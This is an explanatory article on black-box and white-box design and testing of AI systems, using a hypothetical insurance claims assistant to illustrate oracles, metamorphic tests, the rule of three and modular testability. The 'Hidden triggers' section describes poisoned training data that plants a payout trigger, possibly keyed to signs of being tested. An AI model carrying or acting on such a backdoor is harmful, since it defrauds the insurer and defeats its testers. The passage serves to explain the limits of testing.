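# Black-box and white-box design of AI systems: what a developer can test, debug and control

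## What makes a system a black box or a white box

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs, while a white box is one whose inner structure they can examine. Both terms come from electrical engineering. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to discuss whether to train one large model to do a whole job and judge it by its results, or to divide the job among smaller parts that people can read, test and replace one at a time. The choice affects most later work, from testing the system before release to tracing a mistake to its cause.

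### Models, parts and a claims assistant

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than chosen by a person. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) describes the usual training method, gradient descent. A computer works out which direction to change the weights to improve the model's performance on some measure, moves them a small step that way, and repeats this many times until performance stops improving. Most current models are neural networks, in which layers of simple arithmetic combine the input with the weights. The intermediate values that a network computes are called activations. The network computes new activations for every input, while its weights normally stay fixed after training.

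A language model computes which word or piece of a word is likely to follow a given text. It produces longer texts, such as a letter or a computer program, by repeating this step. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and letting its output determine which tool runs next.

In engineering, a specification is a statement of what a system or part must do, precise enough for someone to check whether it does. An interface is the agreed form of what one part passes to another.

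Suppose a travel insurer wants software to settle claims for delayed flights. A customer whose flight left fourteen hours late sends in a boarding pass, an email from the airline and a photo of a hotel bill. Her policy covers hotel costs, up to a limit, when a flight is delayed by more than twelve hours.

In version A of the assistant, one language model receives her documents together with the insurer's policy texts and writes the decision letter. Engineers call this an end-to-end system because a single trained model maps the raw input to the final output, and nobody has defined any steps in between. The model presumably compares the fourteen hours with the twelve-hour threshold, but no line of code shows where it does so.

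Version B has four parts. A document reader, which is a trained model, turns the customer's files into a short record: flight number, hours of delay, amount spent, and currency. A policy finder looks up her contract and returns the threshold and the limit. An eligibility rule, a few lines of ordinary hand-written code, compares the delay with the threshold and computes the payment. A letter writer, again a language model, puts the result into polite prose. This is a modular system, in which separate parts, some learned and some hand-written, exchange data in a form that the developer fixed. The record is the interface between the reader and the rule. A specification of the rule is "If the delay exceeds the threshold, pay the bill up to the limit; otherwise pay nothing."

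Most engineers would call version A the black box and version B the white box. This is roughly right, but both terms have picked up several meanings, and version B fits some meanings of "white box" better than others.

### Wiener's plan and Ashby's sealed box

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) defined both terms in a footnote that he added to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in animals and machines. He described a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of an input voltage, and whose structure the engineer need not know. A white box was a similar network that its builders had made according to a "definite structural plan" to produce a relation between input and output that they had chosen beforehand. A white box in this sense is built to a specification as well as open to inspection.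 Wiener also warned that the two terms were "of not very well determined usage", which is still true.

Wiener needed the pair for an experiment. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into an unknown device and a set of white boxes, each of which computes one known mathematical function of its input. The unknown device outputs *y*, and the white boxes output *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on. The engineer multiplies *y* by each *w* and averages the product over time. Each average is a coefficient *c*, which measures how much of that white box's behaviour the unknown device contains, and the sum *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + *c*₃*w*₃ + … approximates *y*. Wiener chose functions whose outputs are statistically independent enough (orthogonal) that this sum has the lowest mean squared error those functions can give. With suitable feedback, he added, the assembly can set the coefficients automatically.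 The finished assembly does what the black box does "even though its internal structure may be vastly different", so copying a device's behaviour this way does not reveal its mechanism.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described the black-box problem as one faced by an engineer. The engineer has a sealed device with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltages or shocks, and output terminals, where he observes what he can. He has to deduce from this what is inside. Ashby reported that the problem had come up literally when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

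Ashby imagined a box fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally pushes a button marked "!" and the box becomes 20 degrees hotter. Ashby called such a dated record of inputs and outputs a protocol. He concluded that everything anyone can learn about a black box comes from reworking its protocol, "all that, and nothing more". Systems engineers still credit their definition to him. SEBoK's *Black-Box System (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the profession's shared reference work, defines a black-box system as any device that an observer views solely in terms of its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them.

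Ashby thought the label depended partly on what the observer can see. A cyclist can see every link between pedal and wheel, but not the forces that hold the metal together, and a child learns to ride knowing only that pressing the pedals turns the wheels. In that sense, he wrote, all real objects are black boxes. He also described a calculator that produces a 1 or a 2 depending on the magnetisation of a spot on a tape, which depends on whether an operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape predicts the next number from the tape's present state, while one who cannot see it has to ask about the switch and will insist that the machine has a memory. Ashby argued that the two observers are describing different systems because they can see different parts of the machine.

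Software testers changed the use of the words again, applying them to the testing method instead of the object. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *black box testing* entry covers methods that assume no knowledge of a program's internal structure, and the *White Box Testing* entry covers methods that assume "explicit and substantial knowledge" of it. The same program can be tested both ways, and a black-box tester may have the source code but not consult it. Testers also use "glass box" to mean white box. According to the *glass box* article from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, the testing sense requires only that the program be open to inspection, while in machine learning the phrase means a model built so that people can follow it, such as a short decision tree.

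### Access, understanding and plan

The distinction between black and white boxes mixes up at least three properties. Access means that someone can read what is inside the system, and perhaps alter it. Understanding means that someone can explain why the inside produces the behaviour, in terms another person can follow. Construction to a plan, which is Wiener's condition, means that the builders decided beforehand how input should lead to output and assembled the system accordingly. The table applies these three properties to five systems.

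| System | Who has access to the internals | Who understands them | Construction to a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model behind an API | The company that runs it | Nobody, except in part | Only the training process |
| Language model with open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Nobody, except in part | Only the training process |
| One-terabyte compiled program | Anyone with the file | Its authors, if they kept the source code | Yes |
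| Airliner | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Yes |
| Version B of the claims assistant | The insurer, unless it rents a part | The insurer, except inside the learned parts | Yes, down to the level of the parts |

An AI company's API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's program send text to a model on the company's computers and get text back. Like Ashby's engineer, the customer can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Staff at the company hold the same model's weights and can record every activation, so whether the model is closed or open depends on who is examining it. Publishing the weights removes this difference in access but does not in itself improve anyone's understanding of the model.

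Both language models follow a limited plan. Engineers chose the number of layers, the training data and the measure of error, but not what the weights would come to compute. The models therefore don't meet Wiener's condition, which concerns the relation between input and output. Wiener's self-adjusting boxes also set their numbers from experience, but each number multiplied a function that the engineer had picked and could name, whereas a single weight in a neural network usually has no such description.

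Compiled programs are a more awkward case. Much commercial software is sold in compiled form, which means the source code that people wrote has been translated into instructions for the processor, and most of the names and comments that explained it are gone. An engineer with a terabyte of these instructions can read every bit and run the program one step at a time, and still have no idea what most of it is for. The program still follows a plan that its developers could explain to the engineer, whereas nobody has such a plan for a language model.

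All three properties hold for the airliner's manufacturer, and for the compiled program's developers if they kept the source code. The airliner's passengers use it with neither access nor understanding. A person can also understand more of a system than they can inspect. For example, a mechanic who has taken apart many engines of one type can often explain a noise in another of that type without opening the bonnet.

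Version B is part white box and part black box. Its developer planned how the parts divide the work and can read every record that passes between them, and the eligibility rule is open in all three senses. The document reader and the letter writer are neural networks, so having access to them does not mean understanding how they work. If the insurer rents the letter writer through an API, it also loses access to that part.

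### The dispute over neural networks

People who study the risks of AI disagreed about these terms in 2023. Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay, "AI is easy to control", that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent and relied repeatedly on the claim that AIs are white boxes and human brains are black boxes. Belrose had argued earlier that year that neural networks are white boxes because developers have "full read-write access to their internals". A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Scanners detect only coarse traces of its activity, such as blood flow, electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells, and nobody has a map of the wiring. A network's weights, by contrast, are all stored on disk, and gradient descent can adjust every one of them. Belrose and Pope argue that this gives developers a strong means of control.

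In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) was tired of the terms "black box" and "white box", though he did not dispute the facts about access. He wrote that different fields use the terms differently, and he wished everyone would drop both and say what they meant. He offered two statements instead, which he hoped people on all sides could accept.

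One concerns explanation. If a language model reliably writes "apple" after a certain prompt, finding a satisfying and intuitive explanation of why it did not write "banana" might take decades of work. If an aeroplane reliably pitches left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could almost certainly find the reason quickly. People who work on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain its odd behaviour within minutes. Byrnes granted that some bugs take years to understand, but said that these make good stories partly because they are so rare.

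Whoever trains a language model can view all of its billions of weights and activations and can run gradient descent on the weights. No one has this kind of access to a brain, because even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time.

Byrnes thought that neither statement should, by itself, make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI. The two statements are compatible, because people can have access to a system without understanding it.

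Some commenters questioned the claim about apples. Kaj Sotala, commenting under Byrnes's post, guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions in less than a decade, provided that developers did not keep switching to models that work in entirely different ways. Another commenter proposed looking at the training data. If it contains many examples that push the model towards "apple", and there is a sensible explanation of where they came from, that may be enough. Byrnes's "decades" was a guess from December 2023, hedged with "might". His claim that the explanation does not come with the weights is stronger. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply to the essay, also objects that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside, though it counts having them as a reason for hope.

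Belrose replied to Byrnes in the comments that the argument applies wherever developers use "white-box optimization" to shape a system, as opposed to carrots and sticks or carefully worded prompts. "White box" here describes what the developer does to the network, much as testers use the term for what they do to a program. The testers' definition does not fully support Belrose, however. NIST requires substantial knowledge of the internal structure, and a developer knows a network's arithmetic exactly but knows rather little about which parts of it do what. Calling a neural network a white box is defensible if the speaker means access, but misleading if a listener concludes that someone can explain how the network works or designed it in advance.

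### Hiding the inside on purpose

Programmers also create black boxes deliberately and consider it good practice. The computer scientist David Parnas (1972) argued for this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using a small indexing program as his example. The program takes lines of text, forms new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. Parnas believed that most programmers would write a separate module for each step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing). All the modules would then rely on the same layout of characters in memory, so changing that layout would mean changing every module.

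In the alternative that Parnas preferred, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get what they need, such as the third character of the second word of a given line. How it stores the lines is hidden from the other modules, so a change of layout affects only the storage module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision behind an interface that should "reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". He found that his own design fell short of this standard. It required the module that shifts the lines to deliver them in a particular order, which the other modules did not need. This requirement ruled out a good version that would have produced the lines alphabetically from the start.

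This kind of hiding makes a program easier to understand because a person can study one module at a time. In version B, for example, the programmer who writes the eligibility rule needs only the four-field record from the document reader. The insurer could replace the reader with a newer model, or with a clerk who types in the record, without changing the rule.

The rule and the reader look alike from outside because each sits behind an interface. Someone who opens the rule finds a comparison of two numbers. The reader contains perhaps millions of weights, and no one at the insurer can point to the ones that turned a smudged 14 into an 11 and cost the customer her hotel bill. Looking inside therefore removes opacity by choice, as in the rule, but not opacity by ignorance, as in the reader.

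According to Ashby, a developer can predict the behaviour of a machine built from closed boxes if each box has been studied in isolation until its responses are completely known, and the boxes are then connected in a known pattern. The eligibility rule's responses can be completely known, because it takes a few numbers and its code covers every combination of them. The document reader's cannot, because nobody can try it on every possible photograph of a hotel bill. Anyone can read Version B's plan, but two of its four parts are black boxes that its developer knows only from the cases tried so far.

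## What tests from the outside can show

To test a system from the outside, a tester chooses inputs, runs the system on them and judges the outputs. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) describes a test bench with a generator that supplies the inputs and a test oracle, which may be a program or a person, that judges each output.

An insurer testing version A of the claims assistant might take 1,000 old claims, feed the documents and policies to the model, and check the letters it produces. It can test version B the same way, since both versions take in documents and produce letters. The insurer has plenty of old claims and either version can process them quickly, so most of the work is in judging the letters.

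### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A test oracle is a procedure that makes this judgement. It is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Test oracles cannot in general be both. Suppose the insurer's oracle is a one-line program that rejects any letter offering a payment above the policy limit. It is complete because it accepts every correct letter, but it is not sound, because it also accepts a letter that pays nothing to a customer who is owed £180. An oracle that accepts only a word-for-word match with a letter approved by a lawyer is incomplete, because it rejects nearly every correct letter.

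A tester can check outputs against a written specification or an earlier version of the system, or look for obvious signs of trouble such as a crash. When none of these is enough, Barr and colleagues note, a person has to judge. The insurer's old claims include its clerks' decisions, which are useful as answers but contain the clerks' mistakes. Letters are harder to judge than payments because, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out, one input may have several correct answers.

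Some developers use a second language model to judge the system's answers. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) warns that such judges have biases, including a preference for long answers and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear. It recommends combining them with fixed checks, human reviewers and repeated runs. For the claims assistant, a short program could extract the payment from each letter and compare it with the correct sum. A model or a clerk would then only have to judge the wording.

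### Metamorphic tests

In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed a way to test a program without knowing the right output for any single input. The tester makes a change to an input that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives a trivial example. A number and its negative have the same square, so a program that returns different squares for them is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right square.

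The general form is a metamorphic relation, *R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)), where *f* is the system, *x*₁ is the original input and *x*₂ is the altered one. If the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ, the outputs must satisfy *R*ₒ. For the claims assistant, *R*ᵢ might be "the two claims differ only in the customer's surname" and *R*ₒ "the two payments are equal". Another relation is that if the hotel bill on a qualifying claim rises by £20 and stays below the policy limit, the payment must also rise by £20. The insurer writes each relation once and can then apply it to every claim in its archive without a clerk looking at any of them.

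For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. The models violated the relations in 18 percent of tests on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from zero to 80 percent. In one case, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered that this was undetermined, then changed its answer to yes when the program paraphrased the input.

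The models are old, so the 18 percent figure is a poor guide to current ones. The study's findings about the method are less dated. When the researchers examined 937 of the violations by hand, only about 60 percent were real errors. Many of the false alarms came from ambiguous language, as when a paraphrase accidentally changed the meaning.

The method also misses errors, which the researchers could check because they had chosen datasets with known answers. In about 27 percent of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, compared with only 10 percent where the answer was wrong and the relation was violated. A metamorphic test detects inconsistency, so it can miss errors that a model makes consistently. For example, if version A misread every twelve-hour threshold as ten hours, it would still treat all surnames alike and raise every payment by the correct £20,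 but it would pay people who were owed nothing.

### Behavioural checklists

A tester who relies on old claims tests only what those claims happen to contain. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a more systematic method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid whose rows are abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events. The columns are three types of test: simple cases with known answers, changes that should make no difference, and changes that should move the output in a known direction. The last two types are metamorphic tests. A grid for the claims assistant, assuming a limit of £250 and a threshold of twelve hours, might begin like this:

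| Ability | Simple case | Change that should not matter | Change with a known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading times | 14-hour delay, £180 bill: pay £180 | Write "840 minutes" for "14 hours" | Cut the delay to 11 hours: payment falls to zero |
| Reading amounts | 14-hour delay, £400 bill: pay £250 | Move the total to the top of the bill | Raise the bill from £180 to £200: payment rises by £20 |
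| Negation | "My flight was not delayed": pay nothing | Add "The hotel was not bad" | Change "was delayed" to "was not delayed": payment falls to zero |

Templates fill the grid quickly. Fifty delays, forty amounts and ten wordings of a sentence such as "My flight was delayed by [number] hours and the hotel cost [amount]" produce 20,000 claims. The tester chose the facts, so a formula can calculate the correct payment for each claim. This avoids the oracle problem for simple claims, though real customers write messier emails.

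When Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to commercial services that classify text as positive or negative, one service failed 76 percent of simple negation tests. Models had matched human accuracy on standard benchmarks for such tasks. Those services are long out of date, but the reason for the discrepancy still applies. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from the training data, which tend to share its biases, and a single average does not show where the errors are. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

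However, the grid's usefulness depends on the list of abilities. *AutoTestForge* (2025) criticises CheckList because its templates are complicated to design and it has trouble capturing how abilities interact. An assistant may handle negation and foreign currencies separately but fail on a claim that contains both.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose version A processes 1,000 claims, a clerk checks every letter, and there are no mistakes. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, and the claims are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

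(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. If 1,000 test claims produce no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 0.3 percent. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year could therefore pass every test and still send as many as 600 wrong letters a year. The 95 percent describes the test procedure. If the true error rate were 0.3 percent or higher, a test of 1,000 claims would find no errors at most one time in twenty.

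Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 claims without an error. A model can process that many, but a clerk who spends five minutes on each letter would need 25,000 hours, or roughly fourteen working years. Metamorphic tests take much less work, but 300,000 of them without a violation only limit how often the model could be inconsistent.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), two researchers at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that systems that can kill people need to be so reliable that testing them for long enough to show it is impractical. Aircraft control systems may have to fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of failure-free operation, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand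 copies running side by side.

Butler and Finelli also considered two apparent shortcuts, neither of which makes the testing practical. Engineers can fix each fault they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but at such low rates this still takes far too much testing. Or they can have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But different programmers may make the same mistakes, and confirming that joint failures are that rare takes about as much testing as before.

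Their argument depends on the failure rate required. It hardly applies to a claims assistant whose mistakes cost a hotel bill and can be corrected after a complaint, but it does apply when developers propose AI for safety-critical work. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates of around one per 100 million hours.

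### When the test claims are unlike the real ones

The rule of three also assumes independent events with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, part of a statistics textbook. These assumptions are easy to violate. If the insurer's 1,000 test claims all came from twenty cancelled or delayed flights, many would contain the same airline email, and the model would tend to get them right or wrong together. In the worst case, the insurer has only twenty independent trials, which give an upper bound of about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

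The probability of failure also has to be the same in use as in the test. Say the insurer tests on summer claims, and in winter an airline adopts a new email format that the model misreads one time in five. If 5 percent of winter claims use the format, the overall failure rate is at least 1 percent, over three times the bound. The calculation was correct for summer claims, and testing more of them would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to winter claims.

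Developers can cause the same problem themselves. If they test on 1,000 claims, correct the assistant until it passes them all, and then report a clean record, they have fitted the assistant to the test. They need to test it on new claims before they can use the rule.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, report how often a model is right on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured whether leading models are right every time. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model has to answer all four variants correctly on repeated tries.

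The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and all five answered every question correctly at least once in four tries. On average, they answered 85.8 percent of questions correctly on all four tries, and the best answered 92.4 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

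The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and its figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Each model answered the four variants in a family four times each, giving sixteen answers per family. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its errors at random, it would get all sixteen right in only 61 percent of families. The leading models did much better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster in particular families. A customer whose documents fall into such a cluster may repeatedly get wrong letters, while most other customers never see one.

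Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions and directions made up 31 percent of the errors and miscounted objects 23 percent. An insurer whose claims assistant reads photographs of hotel bills should therefore test it several times on the same bill, photographed from several angles.

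### Hidden triggers

Besides the number of tests needed, there is a logical limit, which the mathematician Edward Moore established in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results in that experiment but behaves differently in some other one.

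For example, a keypad might open a safe after the right six digits. The lock needs seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six. A tester who does not know the code can find out whether the keypad can open the safe at all by trying all one million six-digit codes, provided he can reset the lock between attempts and knows that it has at most seven states. Six presses are enough to reach any reachable state because the shortest route to it never passes through the same state twice.

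If the lock might have eight states, its code might have seven digits, and he needs ten million attempts. If he doesn't know the maximum number of states, no number of attempts is enough, because a lock with a longer code would stay shut through all of them. So even this most thorough black-box test depends on a fact about the inside of the lock, and he cannot find that fact by pressing keys. He has to get it from the manufacturer, from opening the lock, or from some physical limit on its size.

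A language model with fixed weights and a maximum input length is finite, so such a limit exists in principle, but it is useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages that are 100 pieces long. Sifakis notes that exhaustive black-box testing is possible only for systems without memory that have a finite set of inputs, such as simple circuits. Even for these systems, the set must be small enough to test every input.

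Suppose someone has tampered with version A's training data so that it pays the full limit whenever a bill comes from the "Hotel Miramar-Ostrava". The insurer's 1,000 test claims probably don't include this hotel, because it doesn't exist. The rule of three still holds, since the fault may well affect fewer than 0.3 percent of ordinary claims, but a fraudster who knows the name can put it on every claim. A trigger could also be a date, a turn of phrase, or some sign that the model is being tested. Testers may find some triggers by deliberately trying strange inputs, but failing to find any doesn't show that there are none.

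### Different mechanisms with the same record

Two systems can also agree on every test because the tests leave out the cases where they differ, even if nobody has hidden anything. For example, in all 1,000 test claims, the customers delayed for more than twelve hours might have a hotel bill dated the day after their scheduled flight, while nobody else does. A model that compares the delay with the threshold would then write the same letters as a model that looks only at the date on the bill. The two models would write different letters to a customer whose flight left three hours late, who missed the last train home and sent in a hotel bill with the next day's date. A tester who suspects the shortcut can write claims that separate the two models, which is one purpose of CheckList's simple cases.

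Sifakis points out that a machine could in theory pass any conversational test with a finite set of questions and answers by storing the answers in a table, without calculating them. Developers can therefore use test results to predict how a system will respond to similar inputs, but not to determine how it produced its answers or how it will respond to dissimilar inputs.

### The case for testing from the outside

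Outside tests are still as useful as inside ones, because they directly measure the letters and payments that customers receive. Version B can have a readable rule and a well-tested document reader and still send a wrong letter, for example if the letter writer changes a correct payment of £180 to £810. An engineer who had approved all four parts separately could miss this, but a clerk comparing the letter with the claim would catch it.

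Outside tests also don't depend on anyone's theory of how the system works. Such theories can be wrong, and for language models they are mostly missing. Sifakis compares testing AI systems to vaccine trials, in which researchers have no detailed model of how a whole population will respond but can estimate the effect from a well-chosen sample. He is more pessimistic about language models because he sees no precise criterion for a right answer in open conversation and no good way to sample all of language. His objection is strong for a general chatbot but much weaker for a claims assistant, because the policy fixes the correct payment and the insurer can sample from the claims it receives.

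In his 2026 article, Sifakis also argues that behaviour is not enough for trust in an autonomous agent. He says the agent should understand the norms it follows and somebody should be accountable for its actions. An insurer has to decide who is accountable whichever version it buys. A customer who is owed £180 will mostly care whether she gets it, rather than whether the system understands the norms. But the insurer has reason to care about the mechanism too if it expects claims unlike those it has tested.

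The most practical advantage of testing from the outside is that the same tests can be used again when the model changes. Ribeiro and colleagues designed their tests to be independent of the implementation, so a tester can run them on models from different developers, including models available only through an API. Under Sifakis's "replacement test", one system can replace another at a task if it succeeds on every input on which the old one succeeded. A tester can check this on a sample without knowing how either system works. Terragni recommends rerunning a set of metamorphic tests whenever the model, the prompt or the circumstances of use change, and watching for a shift in the failure rate. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* warns that without systematic retesting, developers often notice that an ability has got worse only weeks or months after release.

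An insurer that replaces version A's model can reuse all its test claims, relations and templates, but the old model's clean test results and the 0.3 percent bound based on them don't apply to the new model. The insurer has to establish a new bound by testing the new model, preferably on claims that neither the insurer nor the model's developers used to choose or adjust it.

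## Dividing a system into parts that can be tested alone

A part of a system is easy to test if the tester can put it into a chosen state and see what it does. Engineers call these properties controllability and observability, and together they make up testability. Briand (2005) cites Binder's definition, under which a tester needs to control a component's input and internal state, and to observe its output and internal state.

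Internal state matters because a component's output may depend on something the tester hasn't set. *Testability of Software Components* (Freedman, 1991) gives the example of a function that multiplies its input by a variable stored elsewhere in the program. The input 3 produces 0 on one call and 6 on a later one because the variable has changed from 0 to 2 in between. Freedman's remedy is to make the variable an explicit input so the tester can set it. Version A of the claims assistant would have the same problem if it kept notes on earlier customers. The same claim could then produce different letters on Monday and Friday, and a tester who didn't know about the notes would struggle to find out why.

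The two versions differ most when the insurer wants to test a single step. Suppose a tester wants to know what happens when a flight leaves exactly twelve hours late, which is not enough for a payment. In version B, she gives the eligibility rule a record with a delay of 12.0 hours and checks the payment. In version A, she must write a boarding pass and an airline email that imply a delay of exactly twelve hours. If the claim is refused, the model may have read the delay and applied the threshold correctly. But it may instead have misread the delay as eleven hours, and would have wrongly approved the payment if it had read twelve. She can ask the model what delay it read, but the letter it writes may not depend on the number it gives her.

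Commercial tools for language-model agents mostly help developers observe what an agent does. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) lists several products that record an agent's internal steps but offer no testing deeper than acceptance tests, which check the finished system. A tester can use such a record to see what each step produced, but she needs another way to put a step into the state she wants to test.

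### What hiding costs the tester

A module that reveals as little as possible about its workings, as Parnas advised, can be harder to test. Voas and Miller made this point in the early 1990s in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, which defined testability as the probability that tests will uncover a fault if there is one. To uncover a fault, a test has to run the faulty code, the code has to produce a wrong intermediate value, and that value has to change the output. Often the wrong value doesn't change the output, especially in modules that turn many possible inputs into few possible outputs.

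Suppose the eligibility rule converts foreign hotel bills into pounds before it applies the £250 limit, and a programmer has given it last year's exchange rate. A bill for 400 euros comes to more than £250 at both last year's rate and the current one, so the payment is £250 and the tester sees nothing wrong. If the rule also returned the converted bill, the tester would see the fault on the first foreign claim.

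Voas and Miller therefore recommended that a module reveal as much of its internal state as is practical. They accepted that hiding this state makes programs easier to change, and saw ease of testing and ease of change as competing aims. There is little evidence on how much visibility affects testability. *An empirical study on the effects of code visibility on program testability* (2017) noted that many people believed in the effect but few had measured it.

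A developer can sometimes have both by showing the extra information only to testers. Netflix did this around 2008, according to *Component Design*, a guide from the AI Alliance, an industry group. When engineers ran its recommendation system in a test configuration, the web page contained hidden comments showing how the algorithm had chosen the films. Freedman warned that the component under test may then differ from the one that customers use.

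### Eighty tests or 160,000

Suppose the insurer receives 20 kinds of document, sells 20 kinds of contract, and distinguishes 20 combinations of delay and bill and 20 circumstances that affect the letter, such as the customer's language. In version B, each of these mainly concerns one part, so trying every kind once on the part concerned takes 20 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 80 tests. In version A, one model handles everything, and any combination might cause an error. Trying them all takes 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 tests. If a fifth part brings another 20 kinds, the totals rise to 100 tests for version B and 3.2 million for version A.

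One test per kind is enough only if the part treats all inputs of that kind alike. That assumption is reasonable for the eligibility rule and the policy finder, but not for the document reader or the letter writer, which are trained models. By the rule of three, the insurer needs about 300 tests without an error to show that a model fails on less than 1 percent of inputs of one kind. Version B then needs 12,040 tests: 6,000 for each trained model and 20 for each of the other two parts. Version A needs 48 million tests to meet the same standard for every combination.

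In practice, a tester would sample version A's combinations instead of trying them all, as the insurer did with its 1,000 old claims. She would learn the average error rate, but not how version A handles rare combinations. The 80 tests, or the 12,040, cover rare combinations only if she can infer the whole system's behaviour from that of its parts.

### The argument from parts to whole

The inference needs four premises:

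1. Each part has a specification.
2. Tests show that each part meets its specification.
3. The parts affect each other only through their interfaces.
4. The parts' specifications together imply the system's specification.

If all four are true, the system meets its specification. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates the ideal case with a tax program. One module computes a person's income, another computes the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each result is either right or wrong for the input the module received, so an engineer can tell which module produced an error, and correcting it never makes the program less correct. Systems with learned parts often do not meet this ideal.

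### Specifications for learned parts

Developers often train a model because they can't write down what it should do. Kästner and colleagues contrast the tax program with a 2015 system that captioned photographs. One model listed the objects in the picture, another composed 500 candidate sentences from the list, and a third chose among them. People may disagree about which caption is best, so there is no precise statement of what any of the three models should produce.

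*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in systems built from language models. It distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. The task "solve *x*³ − *x* = 0" provides both, since it is precise and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. Requests in ordinary language often leave both vague. For example, a user wants the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but leaves out those details and gets the flight time from Italy to France. The paper argues that developers cannot define what a system will do if they cannot say what each of its components should do.

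Developers can reduce the problem by making a model fill in a fixed form. Stoica and colleagues note that this mostly settles the syntax of an answer, not its meaning, so a document reader required to return a number of hours may still return the wrong number. The insurer can also define the delay as the actual departure time minus the scheduled one, using the airline's times. It then has to decide how to treat cancelled flights, as it would when instructing a new clerk.

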